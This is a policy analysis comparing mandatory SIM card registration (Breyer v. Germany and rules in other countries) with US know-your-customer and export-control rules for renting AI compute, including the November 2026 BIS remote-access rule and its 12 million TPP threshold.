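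A breach exposes everyone in the register at once, and warrant requirements cannot prevent it. The thief gets names and addresses, and in many countries identity numbers or scanned documents too. A dealer could use these to register more SIMs in the victims' names, which would make the register less accurate. The German applicants argued that storing the data increased the risk of leaks and identity fraud, but they did not claim that the operators' systems were insecure, so the court had no particular weakness to examine.

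### How access rules differ

The court in the German case had a survey of 34 European states. Fifteen required operators to store prepaid customers' details, and none let the authorities keep their own database of subscribers. Most required an order from a court or prosecutor before officials could see the data, typically in criminal investigations. Only a minority required anyone to tell the customer.

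The table compares the German rules that the court reviewed with Comparitech's findings for four other countries. Namibia's retention period comes from Comparitech's 2022/23 edition and the rest from the 2024/25 edition.

| Country | Warrant or court order required | Retention period | General data-protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No | To the end of the calendar year after the customer leaves | Yes |
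| Nigeria | Yes | 3 years | Yes |
| Pakistan | Yes | 1 year | No |
| Namibia | Yes | 5 years | No |
| Tanzania | No | No stated limit | Yes |

Pakistan looks stricter than Germany on warrants but weaker on data-protection law. Tanzanian operators send subscribers' information to the authorities every month, so requiring a warrant for individual lookups would protect people less there than in a country where operators keep the records.

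GSMA's *Mandatory SIM registration*, an older survey article, reported that at least half the countries with a registration mandate had no legal framework for privacy or data protection. Some have since passed such laws, including Tanzania in 2022.

Comparitech also scores each country out of 18, but the scores are a poor guide to how well the records are protected. A country can gain up to four points for short retention and three for having no cap on SIMs per person, while requiring a warrant adds only one point. The scores also reflect the law and not what officials do, so Myanmar, where the military seized power in 2021, gets full marks for its warrant rule.

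A country's score can also change when its law may not have changed. Tanzania fell from four points to three partly because Comparitech recorded a new limit of one SIM per network, though its earlier edition had already described a limit of one per provider. Comparitech also leaves out countries it could not find enough information about, which may include some of the most secretive ones.

### The case against the German register

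Patrick and Jonas Breyer, two German campaigners against data retention, used prepaid SIMs and had to register them under German law. They complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in 2005 and largely lost on SIM registration in 2012. They then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against them by six votes to one on January 30, 2020. According to that judgment, Germany has required registration since June 2004, slightly later than the date given in some lists.

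The law required operators to store the phone number, the customer's name, address and date of birth, and the date the contract began. If the operator supplied a handset with the SIM, it also had to store the handset's identification number. If a customer left in March 2015, the operator would keep the record until the end of 2016.

The Breyers relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Merely storing personal data interferes with this right, so Germany had to show that the register had a clear basis in law, served a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and was "necessary in a democratic society." The last condition requires the register to meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim.

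The judges readily found that the first two requirements were met. On the third, they allowed Germany some freedom to choose its own methods, which the court calls a margin of appreciation. They widened this margin because European states had not agreed on whether to register prepaid customers.

The court reviewed the law as it stood in January 2008, when operators had to record a name but did not have to check an identity document. Germany added that check in 2016, and a separate complaint about it was still pending in the German courts when the Strasbourg court ruled. The judgment therefore does not settle whether identity checks, fingerprints or face scans are lawful.

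### How much do the records reveal?

The majority thought the interference was "rather limited" because the data did not show whom customers called, when they called or where they were. The register therefore differed from the call and location records that an EU law had required companies to keep for everyone. The EU's Court of Justice struck that law down in 2014.

The Strasbourg judges instead compared the register with the data in *Ministerio Fiscal*, a 2018 case in which police wanted to know who owned the SIMs used in a stolen phone. In that case, the Court of Justice had decided that access to the owners' names was not a serious interference.

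Judge Carlo Ranzoni, the only dissenter in the European Court of Human Rights' *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), rejected this comparison. The police in the earlier case had asked about one phone over 12 days, whereas Germany was storing the details of millions of people who were not under investigation. He also thought the majority had overlooked what the data were for, since a name and address may not be sensitive in themselves but can connect a person to a sensitive call.

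The German Constitutional Court had already answered a version of that objection. It reasoned that police who want to know who made a particular call must already have learned about the call, and that they need separate legal authority for any intrusive method they used to do so. This reasoning works well for a single threatening call, but it is less convincing for the 3,000 numbers at the demonstration, because an unnamed list reveals little about any individual until police use the register to identify the people who were probably there.

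Judith Vermeulen, a legal researcher at Ghent University, agreed with the majority's result but criticized its reasoning. She accused the judges of "conveniently" relying on the Court of Justice's case law when it suited them (Vermeulen, 2020).

### Who may search, and who checks them?

The judges accepted that Germany had made searching very easy and that the list of authorities was broad, but said that all of the authorities dealt with law enforcement or national security. Ranzoni pointed out that the list included the financial regulator, the emergency services and customs officials looking for undeclared work, and that officials could also use the data for minor regulatory offenses. In his view, the government could not justify such a register by citing terrorism.

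The majority relied heavily on a requirement for two laws, which the German Constitutional Court called a "double door." One law must allow the Network Agency or an operator to release the data, and the other must allow the particular authority to request it. The authority must also need the data for its work and promptly erase anything it does not need. Independent data-protection officials can inspect the logs, and anyone who suspects misuse can complain to them.

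Ranzoni replied that the second door was usually open, because an authority needed only a general power to collect information. No judge had to approve a search. The Network Agency reviewed a request only if it had a special reason to, and it would hardly ever have one because requests did not include reasons. Authorities therefore decided for themselves whether their requests were lawful.

He also doubted that the data-protection officials could review the 35 million entries consulted, or that people would complain about searches they never heard of. The majority answered that anyone who suspects misuse can complain, but that does not help someone with no reason to suspect it.

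I think Ranzoni has the stronger argument on this point, though auditors do not need to inspect every entry. They could take a random sample, or look for officials who make unusually many requests. The judgment does not report how often auditors did either.

### Must the state show that registration works?

The Breyers argued that no empirical evidence linked registration to a fall in crime, and that offenders could use false names or foreign SIMs. The majority replied that registration makes investigations simpler and faster, and that a law is not useless just because people can evade it. The judges in the majority did not ask Germany how many cases the register had helped to solve.

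When the German government proposed identity checks in 2016, it said that false entries in the register had become a "mass phenomenon" and that many official requests had produced nothing useful. The judgment mentions this but does not treat it as evidence against the register. Mexico's Supreme Court also required little proof that registration was effective, and struck down the country's register on other grounds.

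Krishnakumar examines registration under another treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds many countries outside Europe. Article 17 prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. He asks whether registration interferes with privacy and, if so, whether the interference is lawful, reasonable and not arbitrary. He considers freedom of expression separately. He starts from the view that the benefits of registration are unsubstantiated and that its harm to human rights could be severe.

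If he is right about the benefits, reasonableness is the hardest of these questions for a government. A clear statute can make registration lawful, but it isn't evidence that a country gains enough from recording everyone's identity. A court that demands evidence of a benefit could reject the register that the European Court of Human Rights accepted. In 2015, David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, made a non-binding recommendation that governments not require SIM registration.

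### Mauritius repeals its rules

In Mauritius the government itself withdrew the rules. The rules followed the recommendations of a 2018 inquiry into drug trafficking, according to Le Matinal's *Re-registration of SIM cards kick starts on 31 October 2023* (2023). They required every SIM owner to register again by April 30, 2024, or lose service. Mauritius Times' *Re-registration of SIM Cards* reported that operators had to store proof of address, an identity card or passport, and a color photograph or selfie to compare with the identity document.

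Shortly before the deadline, Chief Justice Rehana Mungly-Gulbul barred the state from deactivating the SIMs of people who had not complied, according to *Re-registration of SIM cards*, an article on Expat.com. Her order preserved the status quo without finding the rules unlawful.

On December 27, 2024, ICTA, the telecoms regulator, announced in its *Communique* (2024) that the 2023 rules no longer applied. The one-sentence notice gives no reason. Comparitech reports that new regulations replaced the 2023 rules and that operators had to delete the photographs they had stored. Neither point appears in the notice, so the deletion requirement is less well supported than the repeal.

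Deleting the photographs would still be worthwhile, because a customer can change a phone number after a breach but not a face. However, somebody would have to check that the operators had also deleted their backups, and customers cannot easily do that themselves.

### Does registration silence people?

People who need anonymity may stop making certain calls if they think someone can trace them, which lawyers call a chilling effect. For example, a source might not contact a journalist, or an activist might avoid a group chat. Such effects are plausible, but the evidence offered around the German case was mostly argument.

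Patrick Breyer called the judgment a black day for whistleblowers, press informants, activists and people in need of advice. He said in *No right to anonymous communications* that such people often fall silent without anonymity, but gave no figures. Privacy International and ARTICLE 19 argued more broadly to the court that anonymous speech is important. The majority considered only the right to private life and did not decide whether freedom of expression gives phone users a right to anonymity. Ranzoni thought the majority should have considered how a register of all mobile users affects society.

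Registration had broad support among the Kenyans and Tanzanians in the interview study, but it could still have a chilling effect on a small minority whom such a study would barely reach. A better test would compare the change in calls to newsrooms or advice lines after a registration law took effect with the change at similar services in a country without one.

Someone escaping an abusive partner could face a more direct danger. If the partner registered her SIM in his name, he may be able to have it blocked or replaced. In countries that let people look up the numbers registered to them, he could also find any new number she had registered under his identity. These risks follow from how the systems work, but that doesn't show how often they occur.

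### New uses for the registers

Once a government has linked nearly every phone number to a person, it can require other companies to use that link. China combines SIM registration with real-name rules for online accounts, so social media and chat accounts can also be traced to an identified person. The Philippine Congress passed a bill that would have required registration of social media accounts as well as SIMs. President Rodrigo Duterte vetoed it in April 2022, apparently because of the social media provision, according to Privacy International. A SIM registration law passed that October.

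India has gone further than most countries in tying messaging accounts to SIMs. An account on an app such as WhatsApp can normally keep working after the owner removes the SIM. In November 2025 the telecoms department ordered apps to check that the SIM used at registration is still present and to keep the account tied to it. The order covers WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and other services that use Indian numbers to identify their users, according to the International Bar Association's *India’s SIM-binding mandate*.

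CUTS International's *Assessing the Potential Impact of SIM Binding Directives* explains that the SIM must stay in the same device and that web and desktop sessions must log out every six hours. The apps' 90-day compliance period would have ended in late February 2026. National Herald's *Who owns/controls our digital identities?* gives March 1 as the start date, but other accounts give January 2027.

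The department says it wants to stop fraud committed from abroad, according to SFLC.in's *Mandatory SIM-binding*. The rule could stop people who buy a one-time code for an Indian number, since they never have the SIM. It would do less against someone who buys a pre-registered SIM and keeps it in a phone. It also affects legitimate users, such as those who use WhatsApp on a tablet without a SIM or put a different SIM in their phone for mobile data.

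CUTS surveyed 3,600 consumers and 600 small businesses about the likely effects. Their answers can show who expects problems, but not whether fraud will fall. On the same day as the SIM order, the government ordered phones to carry a state app called Sanchar Saathi, but it withdrew the app order after heavy criticism.

Separate Indian rules from 2025 provide for a platform where companies can check whether a user's identity matches the SIM owner's. CUTS International's *The Cost of Telecom Cyber Security* warns that the rules widen the government's access to phone identifiers without clear privacy safeguards. It also warns that people who share phones or use a relative's SIM could fail the check and lose access to banking, health care or government benefits.

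## What do the rules on identifying compute customers require?

The United States has designed two kinds of rules for identifying compute customers, and only one is in force. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify every foreign customer, however small, but it does not appear to have finalized the proposal. Since November 19, 2026, the other rule has required a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center that rents a large amount of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries.

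### Identifying every foreign customer

The 2024 proposal began as a measure against hackers. On January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984. According to the order, foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can obtain records through the courts, and foreign resellers make it easier for them to do this unnoticed. Trump told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers' identities.

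In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Joe Biden directed the department to also require a report whenever a foreign customer used an American cloud to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. He also called for foreign resellers to verify their own customers. The department's January 2024 proposal combined the two orders.

Under the proposal, an American provider renting one server to a design studio in Lisbon would need a written customer identification program, which it would first use to establish whether the studio was foreign. It would also have to ask about beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over the studio or owned at least 25 percent of it. The checks would therefore also apply to an American company if a foreign owner held at least 25 percent of it.

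The provider would then collect the studio's name, address, email address, telephone number and payment details, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet. It would also record when the studio used or managed the account, and from which IP addresses. The provider could choose how to verify the studio's identity, with or without documents, but it would need a procedure for customers it could not verify, such as refusing them an account.

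The provider would keep all this for two years after the studio closed the account or last used it. If the studio stayed for ten years, the provider would hold some of the data for twelve.

Many foreign customers buy American cloud services from a local reseller and never deal with the American provider. The provider would have to make sure that its foreign resellers ran similar identification programs, and stop supplying any that did not. It would have to certify to the Commerce Department each year that its own program met the rules. Providers with a good enough program for detecting and stopping abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

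The AI reporting duty would apply to very few customers. A provider would have 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run if the model met technical criteria set by the department. Biden's order provisionally covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations on a cluster in one data center capable of 10^20 operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 989 trillion (roughly 10^15) 16-bit operations a second, so such a cluster would need about 100,000 of them.

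### Objections to the proposal

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, pointed out that a provider cannot know which customers are foreign without asking all of them. Americans would therefore have to prove that they were American, although the rule was not aimed at them. How intrusive this would be depends on the proof that providers accept. Ticking a box would take customers almost no effort, but a hacker could easily lie. If providers demanded a passport, the proposal would in effect require everyone who rents a server in the United States to identify themselves.

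CDT also considered the retention period too long. The payment details and IP addresses would reveal more than a name alone, since a list of IP addresses with times can show roughly where someone was working and when.

Its third objection was that reporting customers' training runs to the Commerce Department would conflict with the Stored Communications Act. The Act generally forbids companies that offer computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, unless an exception applies. A department cannot normally override a statute by regulation, so it would have to find an exception that fits or change the reporting duty. The identity checks mostly avoid this problem because the provider would keep the records itself.

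Cloud companies objected that the checks would be expensive, would drive foreign customers to competitors abroad, and would not stop hackers who use stolen identities. The argument about competitors is strong for ordinary servers, since the studio in Lisbon can rent one from a European company in minutes. It is weaker for thousands of advanced AI chips, which fewer companies can supply.

The government's argument for the proposal did not depend on stopping every hacker. Investigators lose track of a hacker who abandons one server for another, but a payment record or an IP address might let them find the hacker again, even if the hacker gave a false name. The proposal would have produced more of such records than a typical SIM register does.

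### What the repeal of Biden's order left standing

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the specific instructions on reporting AI training and on foreign resellers. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the Commerce Department still has instructions to make providers verify foreign customers. The department could probably finalize that part of the proposal without the AI reporting requirement. Resellers are a harder case, because the 2021 order describes them as a problem but was not the source of the detailed duty to verify their customers.

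### Checking only the largest customers

The idea of checking only customers who use a great deal of compute goes back at least to 2023, when Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They borrowed the know-your-customer (KYC) model from banking and proposed that the American government require compute providers to identify customers above a threshold, keep records on them, and report those that posed a high risk.

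Egan and Heim wanted the threshold to cover only developers of the most advanced models. It would have to change over time, because a fixed number would become outdated as chips and training methods improved. They also wanted the government to design the scheme with industry, build its own expertise to run it, and persuade other countries to adopt something similar, since customers could otherwise go abroad.

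They argued that controlling rented compute could be more precise than controlling chip exports. Once a chip has left the country, the exporter has little power over its use. A cloud provider can limit how much a customer rents and can cut the customer off at any time.

They mainly wanted to give the government early warning of risky AI development by anyone, including American companies, but they also hoped to close gaps in export controls. The rule the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in November 2026 uses a compute threshold only for export control.

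### Why BIS acted on rented chips

American rules already required a license to export the most advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, but it seemed legal for those companies to rent the same chips in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, as data centers there served Chinese customers. By early 2026 such remote access had become "a path of least resistance" around the export rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

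The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The new rule adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, which govern American exports of sensitive goods. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips, or servers containing them, will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to a restricted company.

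A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country in Country Group D:5. This group contains countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides license applications case by case.

The license requirement has an exception for computing power that a customer uses only to run a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system may not generate new content, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of chips to rank its products, but the supplier would need a license if the retailer also used them for a chatbot.

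### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

TPP measures a chip's speed. It is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 16-bit operations, that is

989 × 16 = 15,824, or roughly 16,000 TPP.

Dividing the threshold of 12 million TPP by 16,000 TPP per chip gives 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch published the same figure. With the unrounded TPP per chip, a data center could provide 758 chips and would cross the threshold with the 759th. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with about 1,700 advanced chips in January 2025. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, which supports this arithmetic.

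Fewer chips are needed as they get faster. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 36,000 TPP, so 334 are enough.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low." The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, would have allowed small orders of more than twice this size without a license. The new threshold is also far below what developers use to train the largest models. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in Biden's reporting criteria.

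But a low threshold makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting an order. A Chinese company that wanted 100,000 H100s would need at least 132 separate data centers to stay below the threshold at each one. BIS also adds together the capacity of "linked data centers," sites connected so that they "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole," so an operator can't avoid the license by putting 500 chips in each of two connected buildings.

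It is less clear whether to add together the capacity that several customers rent. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site. Each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. Some summaries of the rule refer to access by "a company" and others to access by "companies," which would give different answers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies to send BIS comments on how it adds up capacity.

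The threshold also measures capacity, not how much computing a customer does. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year uses over 300 times as much chip time as one that rents 800 for a day, but only the second company exceeds 12 million TPP.

### Finding the company behind the customer

A data center cannot rely on the address its customer gives. BIS treats a Singaporean company that rents 1,000 H100s as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in Beijing. The same applies if a restricted company gets access through an intermediary, such as a reseller.

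The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that uses the chips to train or provide models for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). So if a French AI company rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a client in Shanghai, the supplier of the chips may need a license. To find out who the model is for, the data center would have to ask the French company about its clients.

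Lawyers differ on how much Chinese ownership makes a company restricted. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the license requirement covers any customer that people or companies in a restricted country own or control. But the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), bases the requirement on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. It mentions direct and indirect ownership or control as something companies must look for when they check customers. On this reading, a Chinese investor's 30 percent stake would not by itself make a Japanese company restricted, but the data center should know about the stake and find out whether the investor actually controls the company.

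### What happens if a data center will not answer

A license is required only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the restricted use, and BIS has tried in two ways to stop suppliers from avoiding the requirement by asking no questions. Knowledge in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day, so a supplier cannot ignore strong signs that a data center serves Chinese companies. BIS also expects the supplier to obtain and keep records of how the data center checks its customers and who owns them, according to the National Law Review (2026).

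If the data center refuses to provide this information, BIS treats that as a red flag. It then presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships anything. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the same presumption applies if the data center is unable to answer. This gives operators a commercial reason to keep good customer records, because without them they may not be able to buy more chips.

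When a shipment needs no license, the supplier must tell the buyer that a change to a restricted use after the sale will require one. If the data center then signs a Chinese customer above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)," and the operator or owner needs a license even though the chips have not moved.

BIS had used customer checks similarly in January 2026, when it set the terms for licenses to sell certain chips to China itself. The buyer must apply "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

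The November rule also addresses physical smuggling. It requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the data center will use them for. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

### Whom does the rule bind, and does it reach American data centers?

The rule binds companies that export the chips, send them from one foreign country to another, or hold them abroad. The last group includes foreign data center operators that had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale points out that there is no exception for data centers that American companies operate, so an American cloud provider needs to check the customers of its site in Japan.

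Data centers inside the United States appear to be outside the rule. A license is required only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and American export law defines an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country. If Nvidia sells chips to a data center in Virginia and they stay there, none of these has taken place. BIS also describes its purpose as controlling computing power in "foreign data centers." This is an inference, since BIS does not explicitly exempt American sites, and its phrase "data centers, wherever located" could suggest that they are covered.

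A Chinese company may therefore be unable to rent 1,000 H100s in Japan unless somebody obtains a license, yet still be able to rent them in Virginia. Other controls could sometimes prevent the Virginia rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) that access to chips for AI training may need a license where it could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But that depends on what the customer is doing, and no general rule requires the American provider to find out who the customer is. The 2024 proposal would have created such a rule, although a provider could normally have served the Chinese company after identifying it.

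### The 90-day transition

Data centers that provided more than the threshold to restricted companies before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions." The 90 days include the time BIS takes to decide, so applying by the deadline isn't enough.

WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which legal prohibition these licenses would lift. An operator that bought all its chips years ago and has not changed its customers may reasonably ask what it would be violating without one. The threat of future restrictions will probably persuade operators to comply anyway, since an operator that cannot buy new American chips will fall behind its competitors.

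BIS issued this as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, about four weeks before the transition ends. BIS could still change the threshold or how it counts capacity, but data centers cannot safely wait to see whether it does.

### Does BIS have the authority?

In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised companies that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that its existing powers were enough. The House of Representatives passed the bill on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it has not become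 law. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls." Its argument is strongest for new shipments. Export rules have long restricted what a foreign buyer may do with sensitive goods, and barring the buyer from renting them to Chinese companies is a similar restriction. The argument is weaker for chips that left the United States years ago and now belong to a foreign operator. BIS has to argue that accepting a Chinese customer changes the chips' use. The operator could reply that the chips are doing the same work in the same building, and that BIS is really regulating a service.

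If a court accepted the operator's reply, BIS could probably still make suppliers check the buyers of new chips. But foreign data centers could rent out their existing chips to anyone, at least until they needed more.

BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. A rule from October 2023 required a license to export advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in China, and BIS now says this can include chips in another country that a Chinese company uses remotely. The claim does not cover all remote access. One example BIS gives is a restricted company that uses more than half of a data center's computing power. The National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed for three years without anyone noticing. BIS advises suppliers that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves, but Morrison Foerster thinks its account of past deals can be contested.

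### The two American designs compared

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Apparently never finalized | In force, open for comment until January 19, 2027 |
| Providers covered | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Suppliers of advanced chips to foreign data centers, and the operators of those data centers |
| Customers of concern | All foreign customers | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country |
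| Minimum size | None | More than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s |
| Main records | Name, address, payment, contact details, IP addresses | The data center's customer checks, including ownership |
| Consequence for an identified customer | Can normally still be served | A license is needed above the threshold |

Each rule's scope suits its purpose. A hacker may need only one cheap server, so a rule that applied only from 750 advanced chips upward would miss almost every hacker the 2021 order was meant to catch. A company needs many chips at once to train a competitive AI model, so BIS can ignore millions of small customers like the designer in Lisbon.

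Even with a threshold, a data center still has to ask small customers some questions. If it rents 100 H100s to each of ten companies, it has to know whether they share a parent company in Beijing, because together they would have about 15.8 million TPP. It can check this with the ten companies' ownership records, without collecting passports and IP addresses from everyone who rents a server.

### Rules in other countries

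India has gone further than the 2024 American proposal. In April 2022 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centers, cloud companies and providers of virtual private servers to record validated names, addresses and contact numbers for all their customers, Indian or foreign. They must also record who owns the customer, which IP addresses it uses and why it is hiring the service, and must keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves, compared with two in the American proposal.

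The order also covered virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to keep their location private. Several large VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their servers from India instead of complying. They could still serve Indian customers from other countries, so India did not get the records from them.

The European Union's AI Act requires any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations to notify the European Commission, whether it rents its chips or owns them. This avoids collecting data on other cloud customers, but it relies on developers to report themselves, and the act does not require cloud providers to identify them.

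Malaysia's approach is closer to an inventory. The Vanguard USA reported that the country's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. These figures could reveal missing chips, or a data center too large for its declared business, but they would not identify the companies renting the chips.

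## How far does the SIM experience carry over to compute?

Someone who doubts that identity checks on compute customers will work can argue from SIM registration as follows:

1. Governments made people identify themselves before using a SIM, and this did little against crime.
2. Making customers identify themselves before renting compute is much the same kind of measure.
3. So it will probably do little against the misuse of compute.

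The claim that SIM registration has no effect on crime goes further than the evidence, since no study has ruled out a modest effect. It is easier to defend the claim that anyone determined to avoid registration can do so cheaply, usually by using a SIM in somebody else's name. Whether that claim carries over to compute depends on whether a compute customer can hide their identity as cheaply.

Phone users could hide their identity easily because SIMs cost next to nothing, agents sold too many to look closely at any one buyer, and hardly anyone checked who used a SIM after it was sold. The table compares SIM registration with the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which would cover every foreign account with an American cloud provider, and the rule BIS issued in November 2026, which starts at 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s.

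| Feature | SIM registration | 2024 proposal (every foreign account) | November 2026 rule (large capacity only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number to check | Over 100 million lines in Mexico alone | Every account, however small | About 100 extra license applications a year |
| Price of a purchase | A few dollars | From a few dollars a month | About $18 million for a year |
| Customers | Mostly individuals | Individuals and companies | Companies |
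| Timing of checks | Mostly once, at the sale | At sign-up, with records kept until after the account closes | Before chips arrive, and again if their use changes |
| What the provider sees | Calls, contacts, location | Payments, IP addresses, amount of use | Amount of use, but seldom its purpose |
| Substitutes | Foreign SIMs, internet calling | Cloud providers abroad | American data centers, smuggled or Chinese chips |
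| Evader's resources | Usually small | Small to moderate | Very large |

The 2024 proposal is much more like SIM registration than the November rule is. But the November rule's adversaries are far richer, which could cancel some of its advantages.

### An $18 million purchase

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for renting one H100 in mid-October: $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, and $3.53 as the median of 36 advertised rates. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so 750 chips provide 6.57 million chip-hours. A year's rental therefore costs

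6.57 million × $2.74 = $18.0 million, or

6.57 million × $3.53 = $23.2 million.

GPU rental prices change quickly. At the start of 2026 an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). At that rate, the year's bill would be about $13 million. Even so, $18 million would buy six million SIMs at $3 each.

A seller can afford to investigate a customer who spends this much. If a data center spends $50,000 on lawyers and investigators before it signs a one-year contract, that adds less than 0.3 percent to the bill, whereas a $1 check on the buyer of a $3 SIM adds a third to the price.

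But a compute customer can also afford a better disguise than a SIM buyer can. If a company spends $200,000 on a respectable-looking front, with an office and a local director, that adds about 1 percent to its compute costs.

A compute seller also has more to lose by refusing a customer. A kiosk owner who turns away a suspicious customer loses the margin on one SIM. By contrast, DayOne, a data center company with two large sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one technology company, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. ChinaTalk thinks this customer is probably ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. An operator that depends so heavily on one customer has a strong reason to interpret the rules in that customer's favor.

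The rule's main advantage is that it applies to so few customers. Nobody seems to have published a count of restricted companies that rent more than 12 million TPP. The closest figure comes from ChinaTalk, which reports that BIS expects about 100 more license applications a year. That is a poor estimate of the number of customers, since one data center might apply several times, and others might drop their Chinese customers instead of applying. The 100 may also include applications for shipments to Malaysia and the four other countries where the rule requires a license regardless of what the chips are for.

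If an official spends 40 hours on each case, about two full-time officials could handle 100 compute cases in a year, and about 200 could handle 10,000. Spending the same time on each of the 101.6 million lines that Mexico had registered by November 10 would take about two million officials working for a year.

With so few cases, BIS can also deal with companies one at a time. WilmerHale notes that the agency can tell a company it needs a license to ship specified items to a particular recipient. Inspectors would also have little traveling to do, at least for the capacity they know about. ChinaTalk calculates that three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that the research group Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Epoch's data may not include operators who hide their customers well.

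A Chinese company could exceed the threshold by renting 759 H100s for a single day, which would cost about $50,000. A data center might scrutinize that order much less than a one-year contract worth $18 million.

The economics of the 2024 proposal are closer to those of a phone kiosk. A provider would probably lose money on a customer paying $10 a month if it spent an hour of staff time checking them, so it would have to automate the check. It would then depend on photographs of documents and perhaps a face scan, as the operators in Mexico do.

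### What a data center learns about its customer

Companies are easier to investigate than individuals in some ways. They file accounts and have employees, and a company that can pay for 750 H100s should be able to explain where the money came from. But a state normally gives each person one identity, which is why Mexico can limit each person to ten lines. There is no similar limit on how many companies a person can set up.

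BIS tries to address this by making suppliers check who owns and controls a data center's customers. National Law Review reports that the aim is to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs." Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the provision as covering control as well as ownership, so selling its shares in a subsidiary may not be enough for a Chinese parent to avoid the rule if it still tells the managers what to do.

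The relationship with the customer also lasts longer. A kiosk seller may see a customer once, whereas a data center operator powers the chips every day and can switch them off if it discovers a problem. Some suppliers now want to monitor the data centers too. Nvidia requires its partners to give 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese clients and to join a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

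Meeting the 51 percent condition would not ensure that a data center complies with the November rule. An operator with 10,000 H100s could meet it while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the threshold. The condition fits better with BIS's reading of its 2023 rule, under which a license is needed if a restricted company uses more than half of a data center's computing power.

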